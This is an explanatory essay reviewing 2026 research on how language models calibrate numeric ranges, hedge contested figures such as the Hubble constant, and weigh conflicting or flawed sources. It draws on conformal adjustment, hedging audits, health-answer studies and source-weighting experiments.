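Only four of the nine ranges contained the correct value. For 80% coverage, the tester adds one to the number of questions, multiplies the result by 0.8 to get 8, and takes the eighth number on the list, which is 6. The tester then extends every new range by 6 at each end, so "40 to 50" becomes "34 to 56".

The method works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the old and new misses are ranked together by size. There is therefore an 8 in 10 chance that the new miss is no larger than the eighth-smallest old miss, in which case the widened range contains the correct value.

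Higher confidence requires more questions with known answers. For 90% confidence, the tester would use the ninth number and widen the range by 10. For 95%, the calculation gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine numbers. A 95% range needs at least 19 questions, and a 99% range needs at least 99.

On the FermiEval test questions, conformal adjustment brought coverage close to every requested level. It lowered the average interval score by about 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges (the abstract gives 54%). This score penalizes width, so the adjusted ranges were better even though they were wider.

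The correction can be very large. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) used a version that multiplies the width of each range, typically by 2 to 5, instead of adding a fixed amount. They describe this as widening the ranges by 2 to 5 times, but their formula applies the multiplier on each side of the estimate, so the total width becomes 4 to 10 times as large. For an estimate of 20% with a range of 18 to 22%, a multiplier of 2 would give a range of 12 to 28%, and a multiplier of 5 would give 0 to 40%. The wider range may reflect the real uncertainty, but few users would find it helpful. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, though the rank calculation shows that a 95% guarantee needs 19.

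The first obstacle with contested estimates is again that they have no known answers. Measuring a model's misses on settled quantities doesn't solve this, because the guarantee requires the new question to be comparable to the old ones. A model's misses on the boiling points of metals are weak evidence about its misses on a number that specialists have argued about for a decade.

Mixing contested and settled questions in one test wouldn't be enough either, because the coverage guarantee applies only to the average across all questions. If contested estimates make up 5% of the questions, a method can reach 95% coverage even if its ranges miss the correct value for every one of them.

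A tester could use published estimates as the reference values. The adjusted ranges would contain a typical published estimate at the stated rate, which may be useful, but they would share any error common to the literature. The amount of widening also doesn't depend on where the rival value lies. If a model gives 66 to 68 for the Hubble constant and the correction adds 3 at each end, the resulting range of 63 to 71 still excludes the rival value of 73 and now includes values near 63 that no current measurement supports.

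### Whether newer models do better

Tests published in 2026 still find ranges that are too narrow, although the size of the problem varies a lot with the task.

Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about health, personality and job statistics. The researchers had calculated these statistics from public data, and they do not appear word for word in published sources. The models' 95% ranges contained the reference value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning before the answer made the ranges wider but did not significantly increase how often they contained the reference value.

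The wording of the questions may have made these results worse. One example question, about the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", gives no cut-off, so a model could miss the reference value by choosing a different definition. The question also calls for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey result normally means the sampling error. That error is small in a large survey. A model that gave the likely sampling error would be interpreting the question reasonably, but the range would leave out the model's uncertainty about the survey result itself.

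Coverage was much higher in the forecasting test by Qin and Andriushchenko. They used 1,000 questions about numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. They let the models search older news articles and told them to use wide ranges if they found nothing relevant. For 90% ranges, coverage ran from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. All eleven models fell short of 90% by more than 10 percentage points.

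In the forecasting results, models also adjusted their ranges to some extent. They gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, and they widened their ranges when asked for 95% instead of 80%, though not by enough. Most models' ranges covered more than 80% of the values between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of the values above 100,000. Extra reasoning helped some models, raising Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, in contrast to what Hobor and colleagues found for the same model.

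When the instructions specified no confidence level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. People who chat with a model seldom specify a level, so the ranges they see are probably narrower than those in most tests.

Models are also overconfident when they are given the data. In *CausalDS* (2026), models estimated the effect of a treatment from a dataset and gave a 95% range. For every model, fewer than 95% of the ranges contained the true effect, though some of these figures rest on only seven questions per run. In 72% of the misses, the range was centred about right but too narrow. Widening the range is a good remedy for such misses, but it works less well when the estimate itself is far off, as it was on the American health questions in the test by Hobor and colleagues. When those questions asked for a percentage, the models' median answer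 was 18.0%, while the median correct value was 40.3%.

Renda and colleagues tested six older models and found that their ranges were too narrow for company finances and health but too wide for salaries. Newer models may improve on the 2026 results. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage generally rose from one generation to the next at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three companies have released newer models since.

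### Ice sheets and expert panels

None of these tests involves a contested estimate. The closest comparison is *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), in which models repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise. In that study, 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under low and high warming. Each gave a middle estimate and a 90% range. The specialists disagreed, and nobody can check the answers yet.

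Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human experts with panels of five copies of one model. They gave each copy a different role, such as an expert on Antarctic ice shelves. The copies gave estimates, then revised them after receiving a summary of the panel's views. For 2050 under high warming, the panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both had medians of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, the GPT-5.1 median was still about half the human one, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Neither model reproduced the human experts' results, although both finished training years after the study came out and its results may have been in their training data.

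The model panels did resemble the experts in giving wider ranges for later years and stronger warming. But their answers depended heavily on the briefing. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations from after 2018, the GPT-5.1 median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new observations differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres per ice sheet, and their errors were larger than that. Lorenz and Fritz do not say whether such a large change was justified.

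A panel made up of copies of one model also understates the uncertainty. In a separate test on ransomware risks, estimates from copies with different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before discussion and 0.5 afterwards. Estimates from two different models given the same role differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore consider disagreement between models a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within one panel. Someone looking into a contested estimate would probably learn more by asking models from two companies than by asking one model to play several experts.

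On questions with known answers, where the models predicted the test scores of AI agents, their "plausibility ranges" contained the correct value in 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz caution that these ranges are not confidence intervals, because the models gave no confidence level.

Human experts are an imperfect standard, because psychologists have found for decades that people's ranges, including those of specialists, are often too narrow. For example, the published errors for the Hubble constant, if complete, give 95% ranges of about 66.4 to 67.9 from the CMB and about 71.9 to 75.1 from the distance ladder. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one misses the true value, even though both come from careful teams with excellent data. A model that copied either range could therefore give one that is too narrow.

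People seem better than chatbots at learning from a poor result. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four chatbots predicted their scores on quizzes and other tasks, then estimated them again afterwards. Both groups started overconfident, but only the people lowered their estimates. In a drawing-recognition game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14. The study measured confidence in a score, not the width of ranges, and the chatbots it tested are now old.

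Organisers of expert panels often test the experts to allow for overconfidence. In the classical method, which the sea-level study followed, experts also give ranges for quantities whose values the organisers already know, and those who do well can receive more weight in the final estimate. Conformal adjustment uses known answers in a similar way. With either method, a good record on questions with known answers may not carry over to the disputed one.

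## Caveats and hedging words that models add unasked

Most people who ask a chat model for the Hubble constant don't ask for a range, so they learn that astronomers disagree only if the model mentions it unasked. Current models usually mention famous disputes, as Guey and colleagues found for contested inventions. Results for less famous disputes are patchier, and much of the data comes from older models.

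### A search for unhedged claims

In the hedging audit by Madras and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash searched for contested claims that GPT-4o mini stated as fact. The researchers suggested looking in nutrition, history, economics, psychology and new scientific hypotheses. The sample questions included "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" and "What was the primary cause of the Bronze Age collapse?" Disputed figures could come up in any of these fields, but the instructions don't mention numbers.

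Each search had a budget of 600 questions, in 30 rounds of 20. In each round, Gemini either proposed a new pattern or returned to an earlier one. A pattern might be that GPT-4o mini explains the collapse of ancient societies without hedging. A separate call to the model then wrote 20 natural questions to test the pattern, and a program counted the unhedged answers. The program calculated p, the chance of at least that many unhedged answers if the true rate were the 33% baseline, and converted it to a score:

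E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

κ is a setting between 0 and 1. If 12 of the 20 answers are unhedged, p is about 0.012, and with κ = 0.5 the score is 4.6. Scores from repeated rounds multiply, so two such rounds give 21. When the true rate of unhedged answers is no higher than 33%, the expected score is at most 1, so luck alone rarely produces a high product.

A search that tests many patterns will produce a few high scores by chance, so a final filter keeps the expected share of false reports below 10%. The basic version of the filter accepts the k best of K patterns only if the weakest of them scores at least K/(0.1 × k). For example, reporting 10 of 15 tested patterns requires the weakest of the 10 to score at least 15, so the pattern with 21 would qualify.

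Madras and colleagues then tested every reported pattern on 100 fresh questions. They also ran several simpler search methods for comparison. The table gives averages per search.

| Search method | Patterns reported | Patterns that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Ask GPT-4o mini about its own habits | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Spread questions evenly over fixed categories | 1.9 | 0 |
| Adapt the questions to earlier answers, without a statistical filter | 7.5 | 6.2 |
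| Adapt the search and apply the filter | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The last row combines two versions of the method. In one, Gemini received only a rating of weak, moderate or strong for the evidence behind each earlier pattern, and it reported 17 patterns per search. A search of 30 rounds can test at most 30 patterns, so more than half of the patterns it tested were good enough to report. Topics on which GPT-4o mini often answers without hedging were evidently easy to find.

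As the first row shows, only about one in nine of the patterns drawn from GPT-4o mini's descriptions of its own hedging held up, so asking a model whether it usually mentions uncertainty is a poor way to find out. The fixed categories may have failed because unhedged answers cluster in particular kinds of question rather than across a whole subject such as nutrition.

A pattern was confirmed if at least about 42 in 100 answers were unhedged, so GPT-4o mini may still have hedged in most of its answers on that topic. Gemini classified the claims as contested, and no specialist checked its classifications. If trials have settled the seed-oil question, for example, an unhedged answer to it is correct. Madras and colleagues give examples of confirmed patterns for their image experiments but not for hedging, so readers can't tell which topics had the most unhedged answers. GPT-4o mini is also a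 small model from 2024.

The audit could not have detected excessive hedging. The description of its test suite mentions settled as well as controversial topics and a program that detects disclaimers, but the only hedging search with results was for contested claims stated without qualification. A model that put "may" in every sentence, even when stating settled facts such as the boiling point of water, would have passed that search.

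### Health questions designed to mislead

In February 2025, a team led by Nicholas Tiller put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok). They published the results in *BMJ Open* in 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, the chatbots answered with consistent confidence and few caveats or disclaimers. The only two refusals in 250 attempts came from Meta AI, on a question about anabolic steroids and another about alternative cancer treatments.

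Two experts on each subject judged the answers. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. By that standard 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly so. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives standardised scores by subject, on which lower is better:

| Subject | Mean score |
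|---|---|
| Vaccines | −2.57 |
| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | +4.35 |

One possible reason for the difference is that health agencies publish a great deal on vaccines and cancer, while much writing about diet and training comes from less careful sources. The researchers note that chatbots learn partly from question-and-answer forums and social media. The type of question also mattered, as 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list.

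The audit is only weak evidence about contested estimates, because many of its questions had one right answer that agreed with the scientific consensus. A correct answer to such a question needs few caveats, and the experts also checked for false balance. The main fault was that the answers were wrong, and caveats would have been a poor substitute for correct answers. Confident wrong answers that endanger people's health are still a serious fault, and one of the researchers, writing on mysportscience, describes confident language combined with weak evidence as a real risk. BMJ Group doesn't report how many caveats the answers contained, so readers can't compare the five subjects on that point.

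The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

*Evaluation of the performance of large language models*, which used questions about multiple sclerosis, gave a more favourable result. It rated ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok "yes" for indicating uncertainty and Copilot "partially". However, ChatGPT and Grok got a "no" for giving their sources and for giving the date of their information, so a reader would have had no source or date to help find out what was uncertain.

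### Disclaimers and caveats

Two answers to the question "What is the Hubble constant?" show the difference between a generic disclaimer and a useful caveat:

> The Hubble constant is approximately 73 km/s/Mpc. Scientific values may change as research continues, so please check important figures with a reliable source.

> The Hubble constant is about 67 km/s/Mpc according to measurements of the early universe, and about 73 according to most measurements of nearby galaxies. The two results conflict, and nobody has established why.

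The first answer ends with a disclaimer that would fit almost any number, including the height of Mount Everest or the population of Montreal, so it gives the reader no information about the Hubble constant in particular. It is not much use as advice either, because a reader can check a paper without learning that cosmologists disagree. A reader who finds 73 in a paper on the distance ladder will conclude that the answer was right, and one who finds 67 in a paper on the CMB will conclude that the model made a mistake.

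The caveat in the second answer applies only to this quantity. It gives the rival figure and links each figure to a type of measurement, so the reader can look up the dispute and check whether the model described it correctly. Being this specific also makes the caveat more likely to be wrong.

Many answers describe a disagreement only in part. "Estimates range from 67 to 73" gives the size of the disagreement but not its cause, so a reader could easily mistake it for ordinary measurement error. "The exact value is debated" reveals a dispute but not whether it concerns the first digit or the fourth.

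### What people and models mean by "likely"

When a model hedges, the reader has to turn the hedging word into a degree of belief. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 expressions of probability from earlier psychology research and gave each a number based on how people had interpreted it, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. On this scale, "impossible" is 0, "toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99.

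They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer exam-style questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and used the human numbers to score the hedges. They used AUROC to measure how well the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer expresses more doubt than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means the hedges do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two perfectly.

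The result was clearly above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and test. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's wording did better than two standard methods that calculate uncertainty from the model's probabilities or from repeated answers. On a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o's result fell below 0.5, meaning it tended to express more doubt about right answers than wrong ones, so a reader who relied on its hedges would have been worse off than with no hedges.

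Models and people also attach different degrees of certainty to some hedging words. Duan and colleagues found that models often use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people hear in it, so they calculated a separate set of probabilities for each model's hedging words from its record of right and wrong answers. If each answer contains one hedge, and similar words don't influence each other's values, the best value for a word is the share of answers containing it that are right. For example, if a model writes "possible" in 200 answers and 160 of them are right, the word's value for that model is 0.80. A reader who takes "possible" to mean roughly an even chance will trust those answers too little.

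A table of this kind could help a program that processes a model's answers, but people don't consult a separate table for each chatbot. The numbers would also need updating for every new model. The experiment doesn't measure spontaneous hedging, because the prompts included a list of uncertainty expressions and worked examples of how to use them.

Even if everyone agreed on what probability "likely" stands for, using it with a contested estimate would still be ambiguous. When a model repeats the "likely" range for climate sensitivity, the word has the meaning the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave it. But no panel has assessed the probability that the Hubble constant is about 73. If the same model says the constant is "likely about 73", the word might reflect the model's reading of the evidence, or it might be there because people often write sentences like that.

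### Whether a hedge reflects the model's own confidence

A model could use hedges differently from people but still consistently. If it always said "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a reader could learn to interpret the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and calculating the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. If a model writes "The Hubble constant is probably 67" and four of ten new answers give 73 instead, its confidence in that sentence is 0.6. The researchers defined the meaning of "probably", for a given model and set of questions, as the model's average confidence in all sentences containing the word. They treated sentences with no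 hedge as a category of their own and measured it the same way.

They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences that used the same word. The first two columns of numbers give the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how consistently a model ranked its hedges from weakest to strongest across sets of questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

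| Model | Error, same set of questions | Error, different set | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

For every model, the meaning of a hedge on one set of questions was a less accurate guide to its meaning on a different set, and GPT-5's average error more than doubled. A user who had learned what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers to medical questions could not safely assume that it means the same in answers about history.

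Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors in the table, but they may not show that it hedges well. The standard deviation of its hedges' average confidence was only 8% of the mean. If the mean were 0.9, most of its hedges would stand for a confidence between roughly 0.83 and 0.97. A prediction of 0.9 for every sentence would then be close to the truth, whatever word the model had used. Gemini 3 Flash's hedges were bunched just as tightly, and those of the other models somewhat less so. (The paper's text describes the spread as 17–29% of the mean, but its own table goes down to 8%.)

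Removing the sentences without a hedge lowers the agreement in the rankings from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These two models are fairly consistent in separating hedged from unhedged sentences, but much less consistent in how they order "probably", "perhaps" and "I think". The presence of a hedge is therefore worth some of a reader's attention, and the choice of word very little. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception and kept nearly the same ranking without the unhedged sentences.

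In this study too, the models had instructions to hedge when uncertain and to use at most one hedge per sentence. The hedges they add without being asked could be better or worse.

Repeated answers also measure the wrong kind of confidence for a disputed quantity. A model that gives 67 every time has a confidence of 1 by this method, so an unhedged "The Hubble constant is 67" would count as faithful even though it leaves out half of the evidence. Matching a model's words perfectly to its confidence would solve the problem only if that confidence already reflected the state of the field.

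### What readers do with a hedge

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations, and judge how likely each answer was to be right. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in an answer and the model's internal confidence in it. If readers give a set of answers an 80% chance of being right and the model's internal confidence is 60%, the gap is 20 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones and how well the model's internal confidence does.

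Steyvers describes a disconnect between what models know "and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025). Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps between readers' confidence and the answers' accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence.

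The effect of length matters for single-figure answers. Readers might trust an answer that gives 73 and a long description of Cepheids and supernovae more than one that gives only 73, even though the description doesn't mention the rival measurement. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test a case like this, because their questions had known answers.

The wording of a hedge also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they relied less on its wrong answers, though they still followed some of them. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects in the same direction that were not statistically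 significant.

Impersonal hedges are usually the accurate ones for contested estimates. A model that has learned the Hubble literature well has no reason to write "I'm not sure", but it can correctly write "astronomers disagree". If readers tend to pass over impersonal hedges, the model will have to show the disagreement by giving both estimates of the Hubble constant.

The best evidence on how readers react to numerical ranges comes from research on news and official statistics. In 2020 van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues published five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. They compared plain figures with figures that had a numerical range or a verbal statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was verbal. This offers some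 reassurance to developers who worry that ranges will make a chatbot look incompetent. But readers may treat a range from a chatbot differently from one published by a statistics office, and the experiments did not cover figures that scientists disagree about.

### How many caveats are too many

The argument for more caveats is that a reader who gets only "73" can't tell that 67 was left out, whereas a reader who gets an unnecessary caveat loses a few seconds. Doctors have raised a related concern about diagnosis. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* quotes a study in which researchers write that clinicians preserve uncertainty while models "collapse prematurely into single answers". Training that rewards confident text makes such omissions more likely, so a developer may have to counteract that effect.

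The complaint against constant hedging is that a warning on every answer is no warning at all. Simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose one in five of the figures that people ask about is contested, and consider four models that differ in how often they add a caveat:

| Caveat on contested figures | Caveat on settled figures | Chance that a figure with a caveat is contested | Chance that a figure without one is contested |
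|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

The last model's caveats are uninformative, because the chance that a figure is contested is one in five with or without them. The model would still do very well in an audit that counts hedges, since it adds them to nearly every contested figure. The first model's caveats are the most informative, but it adds none to 70% of contested figures. The second model is clearly the best for most purposes, but a tester can recognise this only by asking about settled figures as well as contested ones.

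The third model is perhaps the one users complain about. It does as well as the second on contested figures, but most of its caveats are false alarms, and readers who notice this will start to skip them. The phrase "worth double-checking" from Metze's retraction test has a similar fault, because the advice is never wrong and leaves all the checking to the reader.

Specific caveats largely avoid this trade-off. A model can easily add "values may change" to an answer about the speed of light, but to add a caveat like the one in the second Hubble answer, it would have to invent a rival measurement. Requiring a caveat to name both figures and their methods therefore discourages caveats where no dispute exists. Models can still invent a measurement or present a discarded estimate as a current one, but the caveat then names a measurement that readers can check, which "values may change" does not.

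None of these studies measures how often current models hedge settled figures. The closest evidence is GPT-4o's misplaced doubts about school arithmetic, but those came from a prompt that encouraged hedging. A direct test would pair each contested quantity with a settled one from the same field, such as the Hubble constant with the speed of light, and ask about both in the same neutral words. The tester would then count only the caveats that mention a specific disagreement and check whether that disagreement exists.

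## Answers built from sources that disagree

When a chat model searches before it answers, the documents it retrieves may contain conflicting estimates. The answer will give the range only if the search returns estimates from both sides and the model detects the conflict, weighs the estimates sensibly and keeps both in its summary. Failures at these steps compound. If a search returns both sides 90% of the time, the model detects the conflict in 90% of those cases, and its summary keeps both figures in 80% of the cases where it detects the conflict, only about 65% of answers will give the range.

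### What the search returns

A model that searches for "Hubble constant from Cepheids" will get papers on the distance ladder and may miss the CMB value. A search that returns only a few pages can also miss the disagreement. If 70% of the relevant pages gave the ladder value and a search picked three at random, all three would give that value 34% of the time. With ten pages, the chance that all of them would give it falls to 3%. Real search engines rank pages instead of picking them at random, so the true chance could be much higher or lower.

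Retrieved sources often contradict each other. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened for a quarter of the questions, even though the questions were unambiguous.

The search may also return only part of a document. Many journals charge for full articles, so a model often reads just the abstract. Thelwall's *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* used GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion, which a model limited to abstracts doesn't read. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. The test used one model and journals from one publisher.

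*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes search tools in which a small model, GPT-5 mini, summarises each web page before the main model reads it. If the summary omits an error bar or a conflicting estimate, the main model cannot recover it.

### Whether the model notices the conflict

Current models can usually detect a contradiction when they check one claim against one document at a time. Liu and colleagues tested this step of ConflictScore on 2,293 claims, 1,280 of which had documents both for and against them. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict for about 2% of the other claims. It did worst on ambiguous questions, where it found 84% of the conflicts. One such question was about the population of a small town, for which the documents gave figures from different dates.

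A chat model normally reads all its documents together, which is harder than reading them separately. Liu and colleagues note that models doing this tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

They also tested whether asking for balance helps. Three models wrote short reports on 100 topics from contradictory passages. They were given three different prompts: a plain request for a report, an instruction to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a set of detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict, so lower is better.

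| Model | No request for balance | Short request | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The short request lowered the share by less than two percentage points for every model, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's reports worse than they were with no request. The scoring may be partly at fault, because detailed attribution can lead a model to write "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as separate claims rather than one combined claim, and the program may then count each as taking a side. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility and call the results suggestive.

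Telling the model which of its claims are in conflict works better than only asking it to consider the evidence carefully. In a test with two-option questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered from search results, received a list of the conflicts ConflictScore had found, and answered again. Its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for the more general prompt. Among the questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. The gain might be smaller for questions with numerical answers, because with only two options, any change to a wrong answer corrects it.

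Detecting that sources conflict doesn't identify which one is right. In one of the answers that the feedback made worse, a model had correctly said that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum. After the feedback, it answered that chewing gum is illegal, because that claim appeared on several official-looking pages. ConflictScore treats every document as equally reliable, and the model followed the majority.

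### How much weight each source gets

Pradhan and Goley studied how models weigh sources in more than a million trials. In each trial, a model read a workplace message thread in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party each gave a figure for the same quantity. A colleague then asked the model for its best estimate. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. In one version of the disease thread, the analyst estimates that 2.0% of a county's residents are infected, while the health officer, the hospitals and the school nurses report 9.0%, 8.5% and 8.0%.

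The researchers varied how the analyst presented the figure:

- The analyst gave the figure alone.
- The analyst described a suitable method, either without statistics or with valid ones.
- The analyst described the same suitable method but gave statistics that it could not have produced.
- The analyst used technical jargon from a method that did not fit the task, with or without statistics.

They also varied how many sources agreed with the analyst and whether the sources disclosed conflicts of interest.

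The impossible statistics differed in how hard they were to spot. In the retention thread, the analyst had data on 2,400 accounts and reported that the company kept 75% of its customers. The valid version gave a 95% interval of 72% to 78%, and the impossible one gave 74.97% to 75.03%. An interval that narrow would require a simple random sample of about eight million accounts. In the disease thread, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, although measurement error limits such a correlation to about 0.75.

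The advertising thread needed more specialised knowledge. The analyst compared 14 regions, seven with the advertisements and seven without, and reported a p-value of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test based on reshuffling the groups can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. When the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst, a bare figure or unsuitable jargon had little influence on the models. A suitable method moved their estimates most of the way to the analyst's figure. Adding valid statistics moved the estimates closer still, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect. For example, if the method alone scored 0.50 on the Source Preference Index, where 0 means following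 the other sources and 1 means following the analyst, and valid statistics raised the score to 0.60, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.57.

The models could often find the same flaws when they reviewed the analyst's claim by itself. All six identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five identified the impossible correlation in 75% to 97%, but GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. None identified the impossible p-value in more than 23%. The models may therefore have produced the advertising result because they didn't recognize the flaw, but that can't explain the retention result.

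In the retention thread, the five models that showed their reasoning questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half the time or more. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 called an interval of 48.97% to 49.03% suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight, estimating 52% to 55% when the other sources averaged about 82%.

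A preference for precise numbers doesn't fully explain this. When asked to name the most credible source but not to give an estimate, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time. They chose the analyst with a bare figure 7% to 36% of the time.

Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal values of the two open models. When a model read one claim alone, a simple classifier could usually tell from these values whether the statistics were valid. When the model read the whole thread, the classifier did little better than chance. This suggests that the model stops checking the statistics when it has several sources to combine, though the researchers can't rule out a signal that their classifier couldn't detect.

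They then added warnings to the instructions. A general request to evaluate all sources critically had little effect. The table shows the index for an isolated analyst under two more specific warnings. One told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and the other was a checklist of the exact flaws to look for.

| Model | Impossible: no warning | Impossible: verify | Impossible: checklist | Valid: no warning | Valid: verify | Valid: checklist |
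|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

The instruction to verify lowered every model's trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce blanket scepticism, but their own figures are a little more encouraging because the checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5. However, a user would have to know the flaw in advance to write such a checklist, and three of the models trusted valid statistics less when given it.

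The instructions required a "single number", so the study doesn't test whether a model would volunteer a range. In the disease thread, an index of 0.67 corresponds to a prevalence of 4.1%, which none of the four sources reported. The health officer in the thread has to decide whether to recommend closing schools, and it would be more useful to tell them that three sources suggest 8% to 9% and one suggests 2%.

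### What survives in the summary

A model can weigh its sources well and still lose details when it writes the answer. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

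The researchers looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a result about a specific group into a statement about a whole category, put a past result in the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation. One original text concluded that a weekly 0.75 or 1.5 mg dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose, the period and the comparison.

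Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows the share of summaries that contained one, first with a simple request and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
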